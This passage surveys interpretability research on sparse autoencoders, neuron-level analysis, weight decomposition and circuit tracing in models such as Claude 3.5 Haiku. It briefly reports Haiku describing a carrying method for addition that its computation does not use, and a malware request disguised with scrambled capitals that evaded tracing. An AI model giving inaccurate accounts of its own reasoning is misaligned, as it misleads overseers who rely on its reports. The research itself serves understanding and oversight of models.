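The first neuron responds to all three features and the second to two of them, but the SAE separates the features perfectly when they occur one at a time. When A and B occur together, it recovers both at half strength. When all three occur together, they cancel out and the SAE detects none of them.

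The SAE learns the right directions without being given them because the sparsity penalty favours descriptions with a low total feature strength. Describing B with features along the neurons' axes takes a total strength of 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37, while a feature pointing along B takes only 1. The penalty also makes the SAE slightly underestimate the strength of every feature. With $\lambda = 0.1$, for example, the loss for A is lowest at a strength of 0.95 instead of 1. TopK SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ strongest features on each input. Transcoders, a related kind of network, approximate what an MLP layer computes instead of reconstructing a single activation.

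### Labelling features and scoring the labels

An SAE produces directions without names. Since there may be tens of thousands of them, researchers have a language model write the labels. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) follows a typical procedure, which works equally well for neurons:

1. Collect the passages on which the unit is most active, and ask a language model to describe them.
2. Give the language model only this description and 20 new passages, 10 on which the unit is active and 10 on which it is silent.
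3. Score the description by the share of passages that the model sorts correctly.

*Sparse Transformer* applied the test to 100 random neurons in a transformer trained to allow only a few neurons to be active at a time. They averaged 0.866, 43 percent higher than neurons in an ordinary transformer with the same loss. The ordinary neurons must therefore have scored about 0.61, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

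The sorting test can pass labels that are too broad. If a neuron responds only to Colorado, the label "American states" will still sort most passages correctly, because few of the passages that don't activate the neuron mention any state. Predicting the unit's activation at every token is a harder test. Choi and colleagues used it in 2024 to label the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A language model wrote 20 descriptions of each neuron, and they kept the one that best helped a specially trained simulator predict the neuron's real activations.

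### Problems with sparse autoencoders

SAEs do not reproduce activations exactly, and the errors can greatly worsen a model's predictions. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a model's residual stream at a single layer usually made the model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Most papers had reported results on scales that made the damage look small. For example, if a model's loss rises from 2.5 to 3.0 with the SAE and would rise to 12.5 with the layer's activation set to zero, the SAE "recovers" 95 percent of the loss, even though the rise to 3.0 is a severe setback for a language model.

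Leo Gao of OpenAI largely agreed, but also wanted to judge SAEs by how well people can explain when a feature activates. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought SAEs could be useful despite the damage. Researchers studying circuits usually work around the problem by adding the missing part as an extra node, called an error term. This restores the model's behaviour, but nobody knows what the error term represents.

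A larger dictionary reduces the error but often replaces one feature with several narrower ones (feature splitting). In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A larger one had three, which responded to letters in base64, digits in base64, and base64 that encodes ordinary text. The sparsity penalty encourages splitting. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes by adding a colour direction and a shape direction, all at right angles and of length 1. Describing a red triangle as "red" plus "triangle" gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single "red triangle" feature, pointing halfway between the two, reconstructs the same activation with a penalty of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. With three colours and three shapes, a large enough SAE can therefore learn nine combinations instead of six separate colours and shapes. Williams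 and colleagues argue that splitting is a fault only if one assumes that a single level of detail is correct.

SAEs are trained to use few features at a time, which also causes a more serious problem called feature absorption. In 2024 Chanin and colleagues described a feature that seemed to detect words beginning with S but did not activate on "short". Another feature, for the word "short", had absorbed the S direction, so the SAE could describe the word with one feature instead of two. The label "begins with S" was therefore wrong, and checking the feature's strongest activations would not reveal the error. A circuit that included this feature would suggest that the model does not use the first letter of "short" even if it does. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by nesting dictionaries of several sizes. The smallest dictionary has to reconstruct the activation by itself, so specific features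 in the larger ones are less able to absorb parts of its general features.

Retraining an SAE with a different random seed also changes its dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed. For SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on one MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features were shared between runs. ReLU SAEs with the sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs at the same level of sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of activation space, not a complete list of the features the model uses. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) responded in *Unstable features, reproducible subspaces* that subspaces can be reproducible even when individual features are not. For example, two runs might choose different pairs of directions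 within the same plane, which would make the plane a more reliable unit than either pair.

An SAE's features can get good labels even when the model has learned nothing. In 2025 Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia transformers with random weights, and in many settings the features' labels scored about as well as those from trained models. This is probably because even a random network gives different words different activations, so an SAE can find features that detect the words. They recommend comparing every result with a random network and measuring how abstract the features are, since a feature for a single word is easier to get by accident than one for sarcasm. They do not conclude that SAEs are useless on trained models.

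SAEs have also done poorly against simpler methods. Kantamneni and colleagues tested them on 113 classification datasets in 2025 and found no consistent advantage over ordinary probes, even when labelled data were scarce or noisy. In the same year, Wu and colleagues found that steering models with SAE features worked less well than prompting or supervised training. Defenders of SAEs answer that these comparisons give the simpler methods a concept and usually labelled examples of it, whereas an SAE can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. The comparisons do not measure that use. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov showed that SAE steering also works much better when features are chosen by their effect on the output instead of by the inputs that activate them.

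In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) challenges the assumption that a direction represents the same content at every strength. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. In another experiment, two vectors each steered towards a different task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated third task. An optimiser found these vectors, so they may be nothing like the directions the model normally uses. Hewitt sees no reason to regard SAE directions as more natural, and asks anyone who does to define "natural" in a way that excludes the counterexamples. Many directions may still behave linearly at ordinary strengths, but a label derived from a feature's usual range may not hold outside it.

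### The case for neurons

Researchers never abandoned neurons completely. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) lists earlier work on neurons that detect particular words or phrases, adjust the model's confidence, or apply rules of thumb in arithmetic. But researchers still doubted whether neurons could match SAE features as the units of a circuit.

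*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by researchers at Transluce and Stanford, argues that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage by using coordinates of an MLP layer's output, the vector it adds to the residual stream, instead of its neurons' activations. The output mixes all the neurons, so its coordinates have no special meaning. The researchers compared both choices on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model has to prefer "are" after "The parents". Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. With RelP as the attribution method, about 200 neurons, out of roughly 459,000 at each token position, were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. Circuits of SAE features were no smaller than circuits of neurons.

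They also asked Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons, and they sorted 23 with especially meaningful descriptions into six groups. Scaling the activations of five of these groups changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most cases. They acknowledge a serious limitation, which is that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. In the Dallas circuit, for example, the six groups leave out 234 neurons.

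Neurons in current models differ from the simple ReLU neurons of earlier ones. A typical neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, through its gate weights $g$ and its "up" weights $u$, and multiplies them:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x)$$

SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU. When $g\cdot x$ is strongly positive, the gate is open and the sign of $a$ depends on $u\cdot x$. The neuron can therefore add its fixed vector to the stream in either direction, and its strong positive and strong negative activations may have different functions. Cammarata calls these the neuron's two poles and counts them separately.

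In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. These figures depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation one includes. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new responses from existing ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might think the combination was arbitrary.

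Cammarata also reinterprets the early evidence from image models. *Zoom In* had shown a car feature apparently spreading into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there to read out later. Cammarata, who helped find that circuit, now points out that no later neuron reads the combination. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 had seemed interpretable, but Cammarata reports that 99 to 100 percent are in a version with an improved architecture and the same size and training data. This suggests that problems with the original architecture caused the mixtures, because a shortage of neurons would have produced them in the improved version too.

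*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study also from Goodfire, reports measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for every token. When the team set the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each forward pass, the model's loss rose by 2.9 percent, so most of the computation depends on the few strongest activations.

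They then asked how many roles each neuron plays. For many occasions on which a neuron was active, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output, and grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Finally, AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons after running experiments on them, and the team tested these in three ways:

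- A judge model with the description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy.
- Activations simulated from the description repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. This test covered only strong activations.
- The descriptions were good enough to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

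Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons contribute instead of what activates them. They used the Jacobian lens to translate the vector that each neuron adds into words. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron adds "John" on two unrelated inputs, one where the answer is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one where it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automated description does not mention the name. Judged by their contributions, neurons expressed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact.

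Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful in practice in a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons were generally better at detecting harmful text than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they did about as well as trained methods. Neurons need no training or labels, so they are at least a convenient baseline that any new kind of dictionary should have to beat.

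### Objections to neurons

The three late-2026 studies measured different things, and none of their figures is the share of neurons with a single meaning. Cammarata's 90 percent depends on judgements about what belongs together. Tigges and colleagues' 92.2 percent concerns how many activations matter, and a neuron could be active rarely and still be incomprehensible. Shone and Dunlap's 1 percent is based on a criterion under which a neuron can respond to any number of unrelated inputs, provided that it adds one concept at a time. That is a reasonable standard for a unit's effect, but under it the "John" neuron represents a name rather than either John.

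inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each, the study measured how many neurons the model must keep on every token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9 percent. In all four families of dense models, which have no router, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the number of neurons rose in every family.

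| Dense family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

These numbers are far larger than the 200 neurons of the agreement circuit because the neurons in the table have to preserve the whole prediction, while the circuit only has to reproduce the preference for one verb form over another. Explaining one chosen behaviour through neurons may therefore be practical even if explaining everything a model does on one token is not.

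inneratom-ai also found that the Goodfire figure leaves out part of the model. Besides the experts that the router chooses, every token passes through a shared expert, which Tigges and colleagues did not ablate. With the shared expert included, their rule keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons instead of 7.8. The router may flatter neurons too. If it sends an expert only one kind of token, the expert's neurons will look selective whatever they compute. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

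A 2.9 percent rise in loss is also hard to judge because, as Bushnaq noted about SAEs, a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in training compute.

The choice of text also matters. Shone and Dunlap note a 2021 finding that explanations of neurons changed with the dataset. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that these explanations are most valuable where a model might behave unexpectedly. The post proposes testing them on gibberish, system prompts, jailbreaks, strings that trigger odd behaviour, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. A neuron's rare second mode might also matter most in these texts.

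Even if neurons are good units for MLP layers, the residual stream may need different ones. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the stream but not among the neurons, at least in well-trained models that use their full capacity. The argument is that superposition in both places would cause too much interference, and that the stream needs compression more. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, about 459,000 neurons write to a stream of 4,096 dimensions, or 112 neurons per dimension. On this view, the case for neurons could be right about MLP layers and the toy-model account of superposition right about the residual stream.

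### Decomposing the weights

Finding the right features would not automatically reveal how they interact. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that even unrelated features can appear connected because all features pass through the narrow residual stream. The effective connection between two features depends on how much the direction one writes overlaps with the direction the other reads, and crowded directions overlap by accident. The resulting interference weights may be large even when they do nothing useful or the two features never occur together. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many such connections went unused across millions of tokens.

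Parameter decomposition avoids starting from activations and divides the weights themselves. Stochastic parameter decomposition, which Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey proposed in 2025, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Each piece does one thing: it measures how far its input points along $v_c$ and writes the result along $u_c$. A piece that reads "Paris" and writes "France" would be an ideal case. Many different sums give the same matrix, so the method has to find one in which each input needs few pieces:

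1. For an input $x$, small auxiliary networks predict the importance $g_c(x)$ of every piece, from 0 to 1.
2. Multiply each piece by a random number between $g_c(x)$ and 1. A piece with importance 1 stays intact, while one with importance 0 may shrink by any amount.
3. Run the model with these altered weights. Train the pieces and the importance predictions so that the output stays the same, the pieces still add up to the original weights, and the total importance is as small as possible.

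Randomly shrinking the pieces tests many combinations of removals. A piece counts as unimportant only if the model works without it whether or not other unimportant pieces are present. This accounts for backup components, which can make the results of single ablations misleading. Because the pieces must add up to the model's own weights, the decomposition leaves no large unexplained remainder, unlike an SAE. However, the early versions worked only on toy models, and the result still depends on how heavily training penalises importance.

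Linsefors cites VPD, a newer method of this kind, which found fewer active pieces in MLP layers than there are neurons. We would expect more pieces if the layers computed many more features than they have neurons. The low count supports the case against superposition in neurons, although VPD would also give a low count if it merged several mechanisms into one piece.

### Training models with sparse weights

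Researchers can train models to have simpler circuits instead of trying to disentangle those of finished models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code, setting all but the largest weights to zero throughout training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few input and output connections.

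The circuit for each task was found by mean-ablating as many components as possible while keeping the task loss below a fixed target. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model of the same overall quality. One task was to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detected quotation marks and another distinguished single from double. An attention head in a later layer used the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type to the end of the string.

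Such a circuit is small enough for a person to check every connection, which is seldom possible in an ordinary transformer. But it explains only the sparse model, and an ordinary model may perform the same task differently. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had difficulty scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. They have begun to train links between a sparse model and an ordinary one, so that the sparse model can be used to interpret the ordinary one.

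### One correct decomposition or several

Many researchers speak as if a network had one true set of parts. Sharkey and colleagues, for instance, describe the aim as carving networks "at their joints", and Cammarata and Tigges and colleagues argue that a network's neurons are its natural units. Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that there is one true set. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules without treating one of these levels as the real one, and they choose a level according to what they want to explain. Williams and colleagues would likewise judge a decomposition of a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose.

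The coloured shapes show why a single dictionary might not serve every purpose, even within one layer. Suppose one later component responds to anything red and another responds only to red triangles. With a dictionary of three colours and three shapes, the first component needs one incoming connection and the second needs two. With a dictionary of the nine combinations, the first needs three, from red circles, red squares and red triangles, and the second needs one. Putting all fifteen features into one dictionary at full strength does not help, because "red" and "triangle" already add up to the whole activation, so adding "red triangle" would count it twice.

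On this pluralist view, some problems with SAEs are more excusable than others. Feature splitting may give two useful descriptions at different levels of detail, and differences between training runs may be harmless if each dictionary predicts the model's behaviour equally well. But absorption and large reconstruction errors are faults for almost any purpose, because they lead to wrong predictions about what the model will do.

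If there is one correct decomposition, different methods should increasingly agree as they improve. The six groups of neurons in the Dallas circuit matched the categories that Anthropic researchers had found in a different model using learned features. This is weak evidence of such agreement, because researchers who already knew the categories chose the 23 neurons by hand.

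## Tracing one answer through learned features

To use learned features as the units of a circuit, researchers must work out how one feature influences another. The first methods estimated this influence with gradients. Later methods replace part of the model with a simpler network, in which researchers can calculate the influence exactly for a given prompt.

### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks and colleagues built circuits out of SAE features. They trained SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of every layer, and used the features and the SAEs' error terms as nodes. They scored the nodes and edges with attribution patching, or with a version based on integrated gradients, and kept those that scored above a threshold.

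One of their experiments tested whether such a circuit had a practical use. They trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M to tell from a short biography whether the person was a professor or a nurse. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. On balanced data it got the profession right about 62 percent of the time. The researchers then examined the features with the largest effect on the classifier and ablated those that seemed to concern gender. Accuracy rose to about 88 percent, and to about 93 percent after some retraining, which matched a classifier trained on balanced data. This method required no balanced data, but a person had to recognise which features were irrelevant to the classification.

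An SAE describes the activations at one place in the model but not the computation between two places. If one feature comes before an MLP layer and another after it, the first influences the second through thousands of neurons, and the strength of that influence depends on what else is active.

### Imitating the MLP layers

A transcoder gets around this by predicting the MLP layer's output from its input, using a few active features from a large dictionary. Each feature reads from one direction in the residual stream and writes to another, so it replaces part of the layer's computation.

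Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a variant called a cross-layer transcoder. A feature in it reads from the stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^\ell$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat{y}^\ell$ are

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_\text{enc}^\ell\,x^\ell\big) \qquad\qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_\text{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

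JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training minimises the squared error of the predictions, summed over layers, plus a penalty on active features.

The team trained these transcoders on an 18-layer research model, with up to 10 million features, and on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 30 million. In the largest versions, an average of 88 features were active per token for the 18-layer model and 235 for Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training 5 million features for the open model Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a type of AI chip.

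Circuits are shorter when each feature can write to many layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, trained separately for each layer, produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced this chain with features in layer 1.

### Building the graph

Circuit tracing explains why a model gave a particular output on a particular prompt. Given a trained transcoder, the procedure is as follows:

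1. Run the original model on the prompt. Save its attention patterns, meaning how much each position attends to each other one, and the numbers by which it divides the stream during normalisation.
2. Replace each MLP layer's output with the transcoder's prediction, and add an error term equal to whatever the prediction missed. With attention and normalisation frozen at their saved values, this local replacement model gives exactly the original activations and output on this prompt.
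3. Calculate how much each active feature, input token and error term contributes to each later feature and to the output.
4. Prune the resulting attribution graph to the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.
5. Label the remaining features and group those with similar roles.
6. Change the features in the original model, and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

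The weight of an edge from a source feature $s$ in layer $\ell_s$ to a target feature $t$ in layer $\ell_t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} d_{s,\ell}^{\top}\,J_\ell\,e_t$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_{s,\ell}$ is the vector the source writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the direction the target reads. The matrix $J_\ell$ maps the written vector to its contribution at the target's input, summed over every path through the residual stream and the attention heads.

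Freezing makes the formula exact because it removes the nonlinear steps along these routes. With the attention pattern fixed, a head only multiplies its input by constants. Normalisation becomes division by a constant, and the features replace the MLP layers. The weights of a feature's incoming edges therefore sum exactly to its input before the threshold, whereas attribution patching in the full model has an error from curvature.

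The edge weights are exact only for the frozen model. Suppose a "Dallas" feature has activation 4 and writes 0.5 per unit along the direction that a later feature reads. An attention head passes on 0.6 of this, and normalisation divides it by 2. The edge weight is $4 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 / 2 = 0.6$, and doubling the activation would double it to 1.2. But in the real model, the stronger feature might also raise the attention to 0.8 and the divisor to 3, making the contribution $8 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 / 3$, or about 1.07.

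A graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If $N$ is the matrix of these shares, the influence of every node on every other one, along paths of any length, is

$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

For example, if one feature supplies 50 percent of a second feature's input, and the second supplies 40 percent of the output's, the path through both contributes 20 percent. By default, the method keeps the nodes responsible for about 80 percent of the influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. Using absolute values keeps features that oppose the answer, but it also makes two paths that cancel each other out both look important.

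Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes, and researchers group them by hand. On a prompt about the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to "digital" in different cases and contexts. The team treated them as one because the model was completing the acronym, so only the word's first letter mattered. They tried to automate the grouping by clustering, but no automatic method covered all the groupings they needed. The published diagrams therefore depend partly on the researchers' judgement.

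### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the paper's simplest example, the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first identify the state and then its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

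The graph contained both routes. "Dallas" features activated a group of "Texas" features. The words "capital" and "state" activated a second group, which promotes the names of capitals in general. Together, the two groups activated features for saying "Austin". A weaker direct edge ran from "Dallas" to "Austin".

To test the two-step route, the researchers ran the model on a similar question about Oakland and recorded its "California" features. They then suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" features in their place, and the model answered "Sacramento". Swapping in features from a question about Savannah, Georgia, produced "Atlanta". Features for British Columbia, China and the Byzantine Empire produced "Victoria", "Beijing" and "Constantinople". Some of these had to be activated more strongly than the original features had been.

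The swaps are better evidence than ablation would be. Suppressing the "Texas" features might ruin the answer by damaging the model generally, but general damage would not make the model name the correct capital of another state. The model evidently has an intermediate state that later parts use to look up a capital. The swaps leave open whether that state represents Texas or something that goes with Texas in every prompt the researchers tried.

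### Planning a rhyme

Haiku also completed a couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, so the model was representing possible rhymes before it wrote any of the second line, even though it writes one token at a time. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, the line ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", the model wrote a different line that led naturally to "green".

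In a sample of 25 poems, inserting a planned word this way made the model end its line with that word in about 70 percent of cases. But features for planned words appeared in only about half of the poems examined. The model may plan only sometimes, or the transcoder may lack features for some plans.

### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". They could characterise features much more precisely for addition than for ordinary text, because they could check each one on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99.

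Several routes ran in parallel. One computed the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activated a feature for that combination, which activated a feature for sums ending in 5. Other routes estimated the sum's magnitude at roughly 92. Features late in the model combined the two results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

The feature for "ends in 6, plus ends in 9" works like an entry in a lookup table. There is a mathematical reason why the model needs such a step. A feature applies its threshold to a sum of inputs, so before the threshold its value for $x + y$ is $p(x) + q(y)$, for some functions $p$ and $q$. It follows that

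$$[p(1)+q(4)] + [p(2)+q(3)] = [p(1)+q(3)] + [p(2)+q(4)]$$

If a feature is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, its inputs on those two sums total more than twice the threshold. Its inputs on 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 have the same total, so it must also be active on at least one of them. So no single feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers.

Interventions mostly confirmed that the routes are separate. Pushing the "ends in 6" features to the opposite of their usual value disrupted the last digit but left the magnitude almost intact, so the model answered 98. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such numbers. The 98 is consistent with 9 + 9 ending in 8, but the same treatment of "ends in 9" gave 91, where the same logic predicts 92.

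When Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. The graph showed no carrying step. The model probably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but developed a different way of adding while training on sums. A correct answer with a sensible explanation can therefore come from a method other than the one described.

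The addition example also shows that feature labels can be unreliable. When the researchers had looked only at ordinary text, they thought the lookup feature represented sums ending in 5, because a 5 tended to follow. They noticed the mistake only because they could test every sum. The same check isn't possible for a feature that seems to represent harmful requests, because nobody can list all the possible inputs.

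### How much the graphs leave out

Without the error terms, the replacement model is a poor substitute for the original. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers of the 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original's in 50 percent of cases. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, so the figure would be higher on ordinary text, which contains many easy tokens. The transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 percent for Haiku and 11.5 percent for the 18-layer model.

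Error terms have no incoming edges, so any path traced back to one stops there. This matters most on unusual prompts. Haiku refused a request for malware disguised with random capitals and scrambled words, but almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. The well-known cases come from that quarter. They show that the method can find real mechanisms, but they are not a representative sample of how a model works.

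Graphs also omit inactive features, although an explanation can depend on a feature being inactive. Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar people suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to know that these "can't answer" features were off. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", a method that works for someone who already suspects what is missing.

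Nor does a graph for one prompt carry over easily to another. Ameisen and colleagues took twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, because the dictionary had split "say 'during'" into narrower features. They also calculated connections that do not depend on the prompt. Many of the strongest were interference weights between unrelated features. To filter these out, the team weighted each direct connection $V_{st}$ by how often the two features occur together:

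$$V'_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s\,a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}$$

With this weighting, the strongest connections were much easier to interpret. But the weighting also hides inhibition, because two features are seldom active together when one reliably suppresses the other.

### Tracing attention

Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graphs do not show why the model attends to particular words. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but not that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless"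 in many such cases.

The missing part has a fairly simple mathematical form. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, so if the stream at the query position is a sum of features $\phi_i$ with strengths $\alpha_i$, and the stream at the key position is a sum of features $\phi_j$ with strengths $\beta_j$, the score splits into pairs:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\,\beta_j\;\phi_i^{\top} M\,\phi_j$$

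The matrix $M$ combines the head's query and key weights. In the Aunt Sally prompt, a large term might pair "the current word is Aunt" with "the previous word was Aunt". Anthropic researchers added this step to attribution graphs later in 2025, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) includes a study of multiple-choice questions.

The number of feature pairs makes this difficult. With 100 active features at each position, one head has 10,000 pairs for every two positions. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) reduces this number by training separate transcoders for the queries and keys of GPT-2, with about 10 to 20 features active per token. That leaves 100 to 400 pairs. It also replaces the values and the MLP layers. But several heads may perform one function together, so explaining them one at a time could still mislead.

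### Whether the imitation uses the same mechanism

Two networks can produce the same outputs in different ways, so a transcoder may not work the way the MLP layers do. In the Copenhagen example with ordinary transcoders, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer graph is easier to read but doesn't show this interaction. If the interaction also occurs in the original model, the cross-layer graph misrepresents the mechanism.

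Ameisen and colleagues checked for such differences by making the same change in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction. The normalised squared error was about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew over further layers. Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better but did slightly worse on this test, so reconstruction error is a poor guide to whether a transcoder has learned the right mechanism.

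On the other hand, the influence of one feature on another in the graphs predicted fairly well what happened to the second when the first was ablated, with a rank correlation of 0.72. The graphs seem good enough to suggest which features to test, but the evidence has to come from the tests. Those tests are lenient in some respects, because researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once, chose the range of layers where the change had the most effect, and kept attention frozen, which would have hidden any effects that work through attention.

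Anthropic released an open-source library that lets other groups run the procedure, with examples on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. Neuronpedia published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind.

### Why two laboratories changed their priorities

Circuit tracing has been one of the most ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer a commercial language model. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say they were disappointed by the progress of such work, including their own. They point to the persistent approximation error of learned dictionaries and to self-repair, which makes the results of interventions harder to interpret. Current models also reason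 at length and use tools over many steps, and a graph of one token covers very little of that process.

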